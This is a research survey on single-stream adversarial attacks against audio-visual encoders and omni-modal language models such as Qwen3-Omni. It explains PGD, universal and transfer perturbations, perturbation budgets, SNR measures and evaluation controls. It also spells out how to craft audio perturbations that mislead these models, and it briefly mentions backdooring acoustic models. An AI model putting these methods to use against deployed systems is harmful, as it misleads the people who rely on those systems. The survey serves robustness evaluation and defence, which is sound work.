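# Adversarial robustness of pretrained audio-visual encoders and omni-modal models to perturbation of one stream

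## What a single-stream attack is and which models it is aimed at

An audio-visual model is a neural network that takes the sound and the picture of a video together and gives one output, such as the name of an event, a transcript or an answer to a question. Suppose the model receives a clip of a dog barking in a garden. An attacker leaves every frame alone and adds a faint, computed signal to the soundtrack. A person who plays the altered clip still sees and hears a dog, but if the attack works, the model answers "siren". The added signal is a *single-stream perturbation*, a deliberately computed change to only the audio or only the video.

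An attacker may well have access to only one stream. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) name three routes to the audio: a compromised microphone, a loudspeaker near the device, and the channel that carries the audio. The loudspeaker is probably the hardest to use, because the room adds echo and noise, whereas an attacker who edits the file controls every sample. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) write that several sensors rarely fail at once, particularly when they are not physically coupled.

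Two questions are central to research on these attacks. The first, still open, is whether newer systems adapted from large models pretrained on broad data are more robust than the networks attacked in early studies, which were fairly small and trained with labels for one task. The second is whether existing attacks on audio-only models, such as speech recognisers, still work on a system that also receives the visual stream.

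Swapping a video's soundtrack for a different one is another kind of test. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a street scene in which a blue car and a woman walking a dog are visible but silent, and the only sound is an ambulance siren off screen. Any listener would notice the mismatch, and it isn't optimized against a particular model. The test measures which stream a model relies on when the audio and video actually conflict.

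### Adversarial perturbations and projected gradient descent

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a network get that input wrong. During training, a developer changes the network's weights to lower the *loss*, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. A *perturbation budget*, written ε, limits the change. Under one widely used rule, no audio sample or pixel may change by more than ε. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, set separate budgets for sound and picture. Setting the picture's budget to zero produces an attack on the sound alone.

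The standard way to find such a change is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Applied to a soundtrack, one step of it reads:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,L(\theta,\; x_a+\delta_t,\; x_v,\; y)\Big)$$

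Here $x_a$ is the original soundtrack, $x_v$ the frames, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\delta_t$ the perturbation after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_{\delta} L$ gives, for each audio sample, the direction in which a slight change raises the loss. The attacker moves every sample by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then pulls any sample that has gone past ε back to the limit, and the next step begins. The frames $x_v$ enter the calculation but never change. A ten-second clip at 16,000 samples a second offers 160,000 numbers to adjust, so shifts that are tiny one by one can add up to a large change in the loss. (The word "descent" is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss; formally it descends the negative loss.)

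PGD finds a bad input but does not guarantee that it is the worst one. The loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points. They conjecture, but do not prove, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a tester cannot conclude from a failed attack that there is none, because the search may have been poor.

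The attacker can also choose a different loss. One of the objectives that Hussain and colleagues use targets the audio encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into lists of numbers. It pushes the encoder's output for the altered sound away from its output for the clean sound, without using the model's answer. The attacker therefore needs access only to the encoder and doesn't need to know the correct answer.

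### What the attacker knows and wants

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute the gradient above directly. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the source, and uses it on another, the target. Which attack is possible often depends on how the developer releases the model. The Qwen Team at Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-Omni (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025), so anyone with enough hardware can mount a white-box attack on it. The team offers the successor, Qwen3.5-Omni (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026), through an online interface that returns answers but no gradients. An attacker using that interface has to transfer a perturbation from another model or search for one by sending many queries, an option that *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026)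 notes for such cases in general.

Perturbations also differ in how many inputs they fit. A clip-specific perturbation is optimised for one recording, and the attacker must repeat the optimisation for each new one. A *universal perturbation* is a single signal, learned from many clips, that the attacker adds unchanged to every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defined the idea for images as a single vector, within a size limit, that changes the network's label for at least a chosen share of natural images. The method goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current vector fails to change an image's label, the method adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the sum back within the limit. At attack time, the attacker only has to add the finished perturbation to the input, which matters for live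 sound because the attacker cannot know exactly what the sound will be in advance.

A perturbation is universal if it works across inputs and transferable if it works across models. It can work on thousands of new clips and still fail on every network except the one it was learned on. Hussain and colleagues combine the two ideas by learning one shared audio perturbation with white-box access to a source model, then trying the altered audio on other models.

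Attacks also differ in their goal. An *untargeted attack* succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. For the dog clip, the attacker raises the loss for "dog" and accepts "siren", "piano" or any other wrong answer. In a *targeted attack*, the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand and lowers the loss for that answer. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers both in one definition, where the main difference is the sign of the optimisation. Targeted attacks are harder, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of untargeted attacks. The paper also separates both from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data. A single-stream perturbation changes only the input to the trained model.

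### Four paths from clip to answer

The models under attack fall into four families, and for this purpose the main difference among them is where sound and picture meet.

A *task-specific fusion network* is trained on labelled examples to do one task. In Tian and Xu's version, a convolutional network turns the waveform into an audio feature, a list of numbers that summarises the sound, and a ResNet, an image network, does the same for a video frame. The model joins the two lists end to end, and a final layer turns the result into a probability for each event on a fixed list. Yang and colleagues write the general design as $h(g_1(x_1),\dots,g_k(x_k))$, where each $g_i$ extracts a feature from stream $x_i$ and $h$ combines the features. An attack on the sound doesn't change the image feature, so it can affect the output only through the audio feature and the way $h$ combines it with the rest.

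A *self-supervised audio-visual encoder* learns from unlabelled video to produce joint features, which a developer then adapts to a task with a smaller labelled set. The best-known example for speech is AV-HuBERT, which Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, trained to predict hidden stretches of talking-face video. A modified ResNet processes crops of the speaker's mouth, while the audio passes through a single linear layer. The model concatenates the two frame by frame and feeds them to a transformer, a network whose *attention* layers let every position in a sequence draw on the others. From the first of these layers on, no purely visual feature remains. (The barking dog is no use here, since AV-HuBERT takes mouths. Encoders such as CAV-MAE, trained on general video, are the ones that could process it.)

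A *shared-embedding encoder* is a set of encoders, one for each type of input, that map the streams into a common vector space without combining them. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) built such a space for images, text, audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor data. According to *From Latent to Engine Manifolds* (2024), ImageBind converts audio into a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time, which an image transformer and then a linear layer turn into a fixed-length vector. Contrastive training moves the vector of an image close to the vector of whatever came with it, such as its soundtrack, and pushes unrelated pairs apart. ImageBind aligns the other types of input to images, whereas the similar system LanguageBind aligns them to text, according to *Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025).

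To name the dog's sound with ImageBind, a user compares the audio vector with vectors for phrases such as "a dog barking" and "a siren", and takes the nearest. The picture affects the answer only if the user adds the image vector to the audio vector. Girdhar and colleagues show that adding vectors from different inputs combines their meanings. Anyone testing whether the clean picture protects the answer therefore has to state how they combined the two, because the model does not specify a method.

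An *omni-modal model* is a language model that takes audio, video and text together. Most designs follow a pattern that Selvakumar and colleagues describe. Pretrained encoders process sound and picture separately, small learned *adapters* project the results into the space the language model uses for its own word pieces, or *tokens*, and the language model reads everything as one sequence. Qwen3-Omni first converts the sound to a spectrogram. An audio encoder with about 0.6 billion parameters then turns the spectrogram into one vector for every 80 milliseconds, or 125 vectors for ten seconds of sound. A vision encoder of similar size, taken from Qwen3-VL, processes the frames. Time stamps on the vectors align the sound with the frames, and a language model with 30 billion parameters writes the answer. Qwen3.5-Omni uses the same design but produces one audio vector for every 160 milliseconds.

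Some recent systems use one encoder for sound and picture instead of separate ones. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), the language model gets both from an encoder in which only the entry layers and final projections differ by input type. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes a single image transformer with fully shared parameters for images, video, audio and audio-visual clips. Families can also overlap. *ImageBind-LLM* (2023) connects ImageBind to the language model LLaMA. It trains that connection on images and text only and relies on ImageBind's shared space to make it work for audio.

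### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that broad pretraining helps. If an attacker corrupts the sound of a barking dog, the video still shows its jaw moving with each bark, and a model trained on huge amounts of video should have plenty of evidence left. Yang and colleagues describe the ideal as a model that receives redundant information from several inputs and can answer from the clean ones. AV-HuBERT's training resembles this situation because it blanks out one whole stream at random, so the model must rely on the other. Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li make a more general argument in the security section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They argue that a large pretrained model could become a "choke point" for security, because if it is made robust once, the applications that developers build on it can inherit that robustness.

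The case where a user adds ImageBind's vectors shows what this would take. Let $a'$ be the vector of the altered sound, $v$ the vector of the clean picture, and $t_{dog}$ and $t_{siren}$ the vectors of the two phrases. If the user scores each phrase by its inner product with $a'+v$, "siren" wins only when

$$(t_{siren}-t_{dog})\cdot a' \;>\; (t_{dog}-t_{siren})\cdot v$$

The left side measures how strongly the altered sound favours the siren, and the right side measures how strongly the picture favours the dog. Better pretraining may well raise the right side, but it doesn't limit the left side, which the attacker controls.

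The opposite expectation comes from the reuse of pretrained models. In the same chapter, Tramèr and his co-authors warn that a pretrained model may be a "single point of failure", because an input that distorts its features can distort every application that depends on them. Hu et al. (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, take up this concern and treat open pretrained models as a starting point for attacks on downstream systems. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that the encoders inside multimodal language models, which are often trained on a single type of input, can carry their weaknesses into the larger model.

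Vision encoders are reused quite a lot in practice. Qwen3-Omni's started from a public image model called SigLIP2, the report on Qwen3.5-Omni also lists SigLIP2 as its vision encoder, and the fully shared encoder in *When Does Sharing Work?* is a SigLIP2 transformer too. Reuse of audio encoders is more mixed. Qwen2.5-Omni used the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, but the Qwen Team replaced it in Qwen3-Omni with one trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. If attacks transfer because models share weights, a perturbation computed on Whisper should be more likely to work against Qwen2.5-Omni than against Qwen3-Omni. Even Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder is not an exact copy of Whisper's, because further training changed the weights.

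Models that don't share weights may still share weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, suspect that similar data, similar architectures and training one model on another's outputs cause this. They propose to measure how widely weaknesses are shared by counting how many different attack inputs it takes to break a given fraction of a group of models. Their experiments cover vision models and language models, so the idea is still a hypothesis for models that combine sound and picture.

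The clean stream may also become less useful inside the model. In a fusion network that joins two features, or in ImageBind, an attack on the sound leaves the picture's representation unchanged. In a transformer that mixes the streams, altered sound can change how much attention the picture receives. Hussain and colleagues adjust only the audio to reduce attention to the video tokens, which could leave a clean picture with very little influence.

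Ordinary pretraining gives a model little practice at discounting a tampered stream. Contrastive training rewards agreement between sound and picture from the same clip. Qwen3-Omni's developers first trained its two encoders separately. In the main stage that followed, video with sound made up about 0.05 trillion of roughly 2 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues had to add a separate component, trained on perturbed inputs, to get a network that could identify the stream that disagreed with the others.

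AV-HuBERT is a partial exception. Besides blanking out streams, its training replaces some stretches of lip movement with other real footage. Shi and colleagues point out that the model must identify the substituted frames before it can predict what belongs there. This gives the model practice at rejecting false evidence, but only in the video. The substituted frames are also random, whereas an attacker searches for the perturbation the model handles worst.

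## How to set the perturbation budget, the controls and the score

A success rate means little without the perturbation budget, which limits the attacker's changes so that the correct answer stays the same. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace the barking dog's soundtrack with a real siren, and "siren" would then be a reasonable answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the budget as part of the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often impossible to falsify or trivially false.

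### Pixels, samples and decibels

For video, the usual budget limits the change to each pixel. A pixel has red, green and blue brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range, which most viewers would hardly notice.

For sound there are several conventions. One limits the change to each waveform sample. Standard 16-bit audio stores a sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and *WaveGuard* (2021), which proposes a defence for speech recognisers, lists limits of 100 and 400 from earlier attacks and calls a limit of 500 "fairly perceptible". Many papers rescale the waveform to run from −1 to 1, where 500 becomes about 0.015. (The limits in Hussain and colleagues' experiments, 0.3 to 1.0 on that scale, are some twenty times larger or more.)

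An attacker can also change the spectrogram directly, with a limit on how much each cell can change. The unit of that limit depends on the model's preprocessing. If the cells hold natural logarithms of energy, a change of 0.1 means about 10% more energy, but with base-10 logarithms it means about 26% more. Neighbouring columns of a spectrogram come from overlapping stretches of sound, so an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound. A careful tester converts it back into a waveform and runs the model on the result.

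A *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) ties the budget to the loudness of the clip. It compares energies, where the energy of a sound is the sum of its squared samples. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, write the budget as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert x_a\rVert_2\cdot 10^{-S/20}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the energy and $S$ is the ratio in decibels. Each extra 10 dB cuts the permitted energy by a factor of ten.

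| SNR | Noise energy relative to the signal | Noise amplitude relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | one thousandth | about 3% |
| 20 dB | one hundredth | 10% |
| 10 dB | one tenth | about 32% |
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
| −10 dB | ten times | about 316% |

An attack can succeed with a perturbation that has a thousandth of the audio's energy. Mousavi and colleagues attacked Wav2Vec2, a pretrained speech-only encoder, at that level, a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. With an ordinary classifier on top, it recognised 95.2% of spoken keywords in clean audio and 5.5% under attack.

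With a fixed limit on samples, the SNR depends on how loud the clip is. If an attacker changes every sample by the full limit of 100, the SNR is about 30 dB for a fairly loud clip, with a root-mean-square amplitude a tenth of full scale, and about 10 dB for a clip ten times quieter. Using the same numerical limit for pixels and audio samples is worse. A limit of 8/255 is hardly visible in a picture, but on audio samples between −1 and 1 it would bring the louder clip down to about 10 dB, probably with a clearly audible hiss. Expressing the pixel changes in decibels too wouldn't help much, because equal decibels don't make a change equally noticeable to the eye and the ear.

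It is better to draw a curve for each stream over a range of budgets, because a stronger attack at one audio budget than at one video budget doesn't show that sound is the weaker stream. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a large comparison of attacks and defences for images, plots accuracy over a range of budgets because a few chosen points may not fully reflect a model's behaviour. Mousavi and colleagues ran their tests from 24 to 36 dB, a sixteenfold range in energy, and the ranking of their methods stayed the same throughout.

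### The scale-invariant ratio

Many audio papers report a variant, the *scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio* (SI-SNR). Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, set out the case for it under the name SI-SDR, as a measure for systems that separate or clean up speech. With $x_a$ as the original soundtrack and $x'_a$ as the altered one, both shifted to have a mean of zero, it is

$$\text{SI-SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \alpha x_a\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'_a-\alpha x_a\rVert_2^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\langle x'_a,\,x_a\rangle}{\lVert x_a\rVert_2^2}$$

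The factor $\alpha$ scales the original to best match the altered sound. The numerator is the energy of the scaled original, and the denominator is the energy that remains after subtracting the scaled original from the altered sound. The table gives the decibel conversion.

Changing a signal's volume can raise its plain SNR, a flaw that Le Roux and colleagues wanted to fix. If a signal is mixed with unrelated noise of equal energy, the plain SNR is 0 dB. Halving the volume of the mixture raises the SNR to 3 dB, although the sound is no cleaner, while the SI-SNR stays at 0 dB. This matters for attacks because some pipelines change the volume. For example, Hussain and colleagues divide the altered waveform by its peak after adding the perturbation, to keep it within range.

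As Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge, the measure ignores changes of volume, so an attack that only made the soundtrack very quiet would get a perfect score.

### Why no score guarantees that a change is inaudible

Both ratios are computed over the whole clip, so a short, loud burst of noise can get the same value as a long, faint hiss. If a ten-second clip of even loudness contains a tenth-of-a-second burst as loud as the clip itself, the burst has a hundredth of the clip's energy and the ratio is 20 dB. A much fainter hiss that runs from start to finish can also give 20 dB. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the reverse problem, in which one short distortion lowers the score of a recording that remains almost entirely intelligible.

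A loud sound also hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, an effect called *auditory masking*, so noise that is obvious in a pause can be inaudible under a drum kit. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, had 200 volunteers rate how different altered music sounded from the original, over 18,000 pairs of clips. SNR had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.26 in a second test, in which volunteers picked which of two altered versions sounded closer to the original. The best existing measure they tried reached 0.44.

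Those figures may make SNR look worse than it is for added noise, because Liu and colleagues also included changes of pitch and speed. A slight change of speed shifts every later sample, which ruins the SNR even if the music sounds natural. Still, even attackers who plan for masking often fail to hide the change. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) shaped perturbations to fit under the masking threshold. For the versions built to survive playback in a room, listeners judged the altered audio different from the clean audio 71% of the time, compared with 95% without the shaping.

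Some studies add a score called LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) calibrated it on human judgements of how alike two images look. To use it for sound, Hussain and colleagues treat the spectrograms of the clean and altered audio, $S$ and $S'$, as pictures and pass both through an image network:

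$$\text{LPIPS}=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(S)_{hw}-\phi_l(S')_{hw}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l$ gives the features at layer $l$, on a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, and $w_l$ holds weights fitted to the human judgements. A score of zero means that the features match, and higher scores mean that the spectrograms look less alike. But people judged photographs, not sounds, and no score marks the limit of hearing. A low score can even occur when there is a lot of noise. One of Hussain and colleagues' attacks has an LPIPS of 0.08 and an SI-SNR of −1.77 dB, which means that the noise has about one and a half times the energy of the signal. Showing that a perturbation is inaudible therefore requires a listening test.

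### Loudness at the source and at the microphone

In a digital test there is one waveform and one ratio. In a room there are several, because loudness depends on where the listener stands. Suppose that one loudspeaker plays the dog clip four metres from a device's microphone, and a second plays the perturbation from one metre away, at the same volume. In open space, sound loses about 6 dB with each doubling of distance. At the microphone the perturbation is therefore about 12 dB louder than the clip, while a person midway between the loudspeakers hears them as equals. (Echoes change the exact numbers.)

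Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, argue that research on attacks through the air has left such factors out. They built a simulator and used it to evaluate attacks on speech recognisers more than 8 million times. Taking the acoustics into account raised the word error rates of Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5% in relative terms. They propose a "Dual-Form" SNR, which separates how well the attack is hidden at its source from how strongly it acts on the victim. A single SNR combines the two, so an attacker could quote the faint level that bystanders hear alongside a success rate that came from a much higher level at the microphone.

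An experiment in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) places each loudspeaker one metre from a measurement microphone and adjusts the volume until every sample reaches the microphone at the same level. This makes the samples comparable as inputs to the model. Measuring how noticeable the sound is to someone beside the loudspeaker requires a separate test.

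### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The *attack success rate* is the share of a model's initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all clips that the model gets right under attack. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 clean clips correctly and an attack makes 45 of those answers wrong. Model B answers 50 correctly, and 10 of them become wrong. The attack success rate is 50% for A and 20% for B, so B looks more robust. But A's robust accuracy is 45%, and B's is 40%.

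If $C$ is the clean accuracy, $A$ the attack success rate and $r$ the share of all clips that were wrong before the attack and right after it, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C\,(1-A) + r$$

For a clip-specific attack, $r$ is usually zero, because the tester doesn't attack clips the model already gets wrong and counts them as wrong. A universal perturbation is added to every clip, so it will turn some wrong answers right by chance. Definitions of success also vary, and Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any changed answer, even if the original answer was wrong. A published success rate is much easier to use if the paper also reports clean accuracy.

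When a model is tested against several attacks, the strictest score counts a clip as robust only if the model's output is correct under every attack. Mousavi and colleagues score their models this way. On a test of spoken commands, a hardened Wav2Vec2 had between 68.3% and 86.3% accuracy under each of their four attacks separately. It was correct under all four on only 66.7% of the clips, because the attacks failed on different clips.

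### What to run alongside the attack

A computed perturbation may do damage simply by adding noise, so the control is random noise at the same loudness. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes this control among the accepted checks that a published evaluation of an image defence had left out. The tester should match the measured SNR, not just ε, because random values spread evenly between −ε and ε have about 5 dB less energy than a perturbation that sits at the limit on every sample, as PGD's often nearly do.

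The number of tries matters as well. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a random attack that gets about as many tries as the computed one. To match a 50-step PGD attack, it draws 50 random perturbations and succeeds if any of them works, which makes it a tougher comparison than a single random perturbation.

An attack can easily outperform white noise, because white noise doesn't resemble any particular sound. An ordinary sound at equal loudness, such as music or a passing car, tests whether any distracting sound would have the same effect. Hussain and colleagues start their optimisation from a recording of ringing bells, so the obvious control for that kind of attack is the original recording. Playing the finished perturbation backwards is another easy control. It keeps the loudness and the overall mix of frequencies but scrambles the pattern the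 attacker computed.

The *stream-removal baseline* is the model's accuracy when silence replaces the attacked sound, or black frames replace the attacked video. It measures what the model can do with the other stream. An attacker who only pushes accuracy down to this level has achieved no more than unplugging the microphone would. The baseline also helps to check the attack itself. An attacker with a budget of 0 dB can add the exact negative of the soundtrack, which produces silence. If a clip-specific attack with that budget leaves accuracy above the baseline, the search was poor. (A universal perturbation can't do this, because it doesn't depend on the clip.)

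A silent soundtrack is an imperfect substitute for having no audio, however. A model may treat the silence as evidence that nothing in the scene makes a noise, and then answer worse than it would from the picture alone. If the model accepts video without an audio input, the tester should run that condition too.

Chance accuracy is 25% on questions with four equally likely options, but a model that reads a written question may score higher from the wording alone. Running the questions with both silent audio and black frames measures how much higher.

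Results also vary from run to run. Hussain and colleagues found their success rates sensitive to random initialisation and fixed the seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. Fixing a seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't show how much it would change with another seed. To measure that, a tester repeats the whole experiment with several seeds and reports the spread. Mousavi and colleagues use one hardened version of each encoder and repeat only its adaptation to each task, with three seeds, so their spread leaves out variation from the hardening. Restarts instead give the attacker several tries at one clip, and the tester keeps the most damaging.

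### When the system has a defence

Suppose a developer filters the audio to smooth it before it reaches the model. Perturbations computed on the unfiltered model may fail, but an attacker who knows about the filter can mount an *adaptive attack*, which includes the filter in the gradient calculation and looks for changes that survive it. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without an adaptive attack "of very limited utility", because existing attacks are tuned to existing defences. They also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the weak points, so a standard attack fails but an attack that uses a different loss or relies on queries succeeds.

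An attack that gets weaker with more steps suggests a fault in the evaluation, because a longer search should do at least as well as a short one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* points out that in the original evaluation of the image defence Sabre, accuracy was higher against 100 steps of PGD than against a single gradient step.

Adaptive attacks are not always the strongest, so a tester should also run the standard ones. Mousavi and colleagues designed two attacks around their own defence, computing gradients through every stage from preprocessing to the classifier. One of these did the most damage on three of their four tasks, but a standard variant of PGD did more on the fourth, speaker identification. If an audio-visual system checks whether sound and picture agree, an adaptive attack on the sound has to change the answer and pass that check.

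### An invented test with 100 clips

In a hypothetical test of 100 clips, each with a four-option question, the attacker changes only the sound. The model answers 80 questions correctly with clean inputs. With silence in place of the sound, it answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others, so the remaining 20 depend on the sound in some way. With random noise at the attack's loudness it gets 78 correct, and guessing would give about 25. The attack might produce any of the three results below, which assume that it never turns a wrong answer right.

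| Outcome | Correct under attack | Attack success rate | Kept, of the 60 answered correctly with silence | Kept, of the 20 that depend on sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back on the clean picture | 76 | 5% | 60 | 16 |
| Loses the sound | 60 | 25% | 60 | 0 |
| Is misled by the sound | 30 | 62.5% | 30 | 0 |

A score of 76 may mean that the model is robust, or that the attack was too weak to spoil the sound. To find out, the tester plays the same altered soundtracks with black frames. If the model then answers about 25 questions correctly, little useful sound is left, and most of the 76 correct answers must depend on the picture. Since the model scored only 60 with silence, this result would also mean that silence itself had misled it. If the model instead answers 50 correctly, the sound is still useful, and the test hasn't yet shown whether the model can fall back on the picture.

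In the second case, a paper could report an alarming attack success rate of 25% even though the attack does no more harm than muting the clip. The altered sound has not overturned any answer that the model could give without sound, so the remedy might be to help the model make better use of the picture.

The third case is the serious one because the model could answer 60 questions from the picture alone, but only 30 when the altered sound was added. A tester who compared the score of 30 only with chance might conclude that the attack had reduced the model to guessing, and miss that it had overridden good visual evidence. Random noise lowered the score by only two, so loudness alone does not explain the attack's drop of 50. If the noise had also brought the score down to 30, the result would show that the model can't cope with loud sound, and that the attacker's optimisation had added nothing.

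Totals can hide some of this, so the tester has to compare the runs clip by clip. A score of 60 could also consist of 45 answers from the first group and 15 from the second, which would mean the sound misled the model on 15 clips and still helped on others. 100 clips are also too few to detect small differences reliably, because a score of 60 has a standard error of about 5. A score of 55 under attack would therefore not be good evidence that the model was misled.

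## The standard of comparison: fusion networks trained for one task

An attack on one stream can make a task-specific fusion network score far lower than a network that receives only the other stream. The single-stream network is therefore a harder baseline for a pretrained model to beat than the attacked fusion network.

### Fusion networks against single-stream networks

Tian and Xu measured both. Their fusion network receives six seconds of sound and one frame from the middle of the clip. They trained it separately on three datasets: MIT-MUSIC, with 520 videos of solos on 11 instruments; Kinetics-Sounds, with 15,516 clips of 27 human activities such as chopping wood and tap dancing; and AVE, with 4,143 videos of 28 kinds of event. For comparison, they trained one network on the sound alone and another on the picture alone.

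They ran three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes ten smaller steps. The momentum iterative method (MIM) also takes ten, but each step follows a running average of the earlier gradients, which helps the search get past small local peaks. MIM did the most damage overall. The table gives percent accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds under MIM, with a budget of 0.06 for each attacked stream.

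| Network | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 72.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Picture only | 66.1 | 66.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Sound only | 36.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |

Whether fusion helped depends on which single-stream network it is compared with. When only the sound was attacked, the fusion network did better than the sound-only network, so the clean picture prevented some errors. But it scored 55 points lower than the picture-only network, which receives no sound and so was unaffected. Tian and Xu stress this second comparison and conclude that adding a stream can weaken recognition. When both streams were attacked, the result varied. On MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, the fusion network scored 15.4% and the picture-only network 11.5%, a difference of four videos out of 104.

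The measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. When the budget for a sound attack doubled to 0.12, accuracy fell only from 36.4% to 33.4% with FGSM, but from 11.2% to 3.9% with MIM. Testing with FGSM alone would make the same network look much more robust. A budget of 0.12 is also large. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, it is about eight times the limit that the WaveGuard paper calls fairly perceptible.

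### Which stream the attacker should choose

The picture-only network is a separate network that never learned to use sound, so it is not quite a stream-removal baseline. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) removed each stream from the fusion network itself, using a 31-class version of Kinetics-Sounds and a ResNet18 for each stream. Clean accuracy was 64.3%. It fell to 23.0% with the sound removed and to 11.0% with the sound attacked, so the altered sound misled the network on clips that it could have classified from the picture alone. Attacking the picture lowered accuracy only to 61.6%, while removing it lowered accuracy to 48.0%.

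Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, found the reverse on a 34-class version of the same dataset. Their network scored 86.5% on clean clips, 85.6% with the sound attacked and 6.6% with the picture attacked. They used a video encoder that follows motion across frames, and they describe sound-only performance on this dataset as low. On AudioSet, about two million clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound event, the two attacks did nearly equal damage. Mean average precision, which is 1 if the network ranks every clip that contains an event above every clip that doesn't, fell from 0.427 to 0.310 with the sound attacked and to 0.339 with the picture attacked. Which stream is weaker therefore depends on the trained network as well as the data.

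Yang, Wei and colleagues derived a bound that helps to explain this. For a network that joins two features and applies one linear layer, the smallest perturbation of the sound that can change the answer satisfies

$$\lVert\delta_a\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \frac{c_a\zeta_a + c_v\zeta_v + \beta}{c_a\,\tau_a}$$

Here $\zeta_a$ and $\zeta_v$ are the margins of sound and picture, meaning how far each stream's features lie on the correct side of the boundary with the closest wrong answer. The factors $c_a$ and $c_v$ measure how strongly the final layer weights each margin, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\tau_a$ limits how fast the sound's margin can change as the waveform changes. The numerator is the correct answer's total lead, and it is the same whichever stream the attacker chooses. A clean picture that strongly supports the correct answer makes it larger. The denominator grows when the network relies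 heavily on the sound and the sound encoder is sensitive, so a smaller perturbation may then be enough. (This is only a lower bound, so a small value permits a weakness but does not prove one.)

Where a network combines the two streams also affects its robustness. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) learned one universal perturbation of the sound for each of several networks on AudioSet. Mean average precision fell from 0.41 to 0.07 for the network that joined the picture's features to the spectrogram at the start, and from 0.44 to 0.27 for the one that processed the streams separately and combined only their predictions. It fell from 0.39 to 0.10 for the sound-only network. If the limit of 0.3 on the perturbation covers the whole spectrogram, the typical change per cell is about 0.002, which is tiny by the usual measure.

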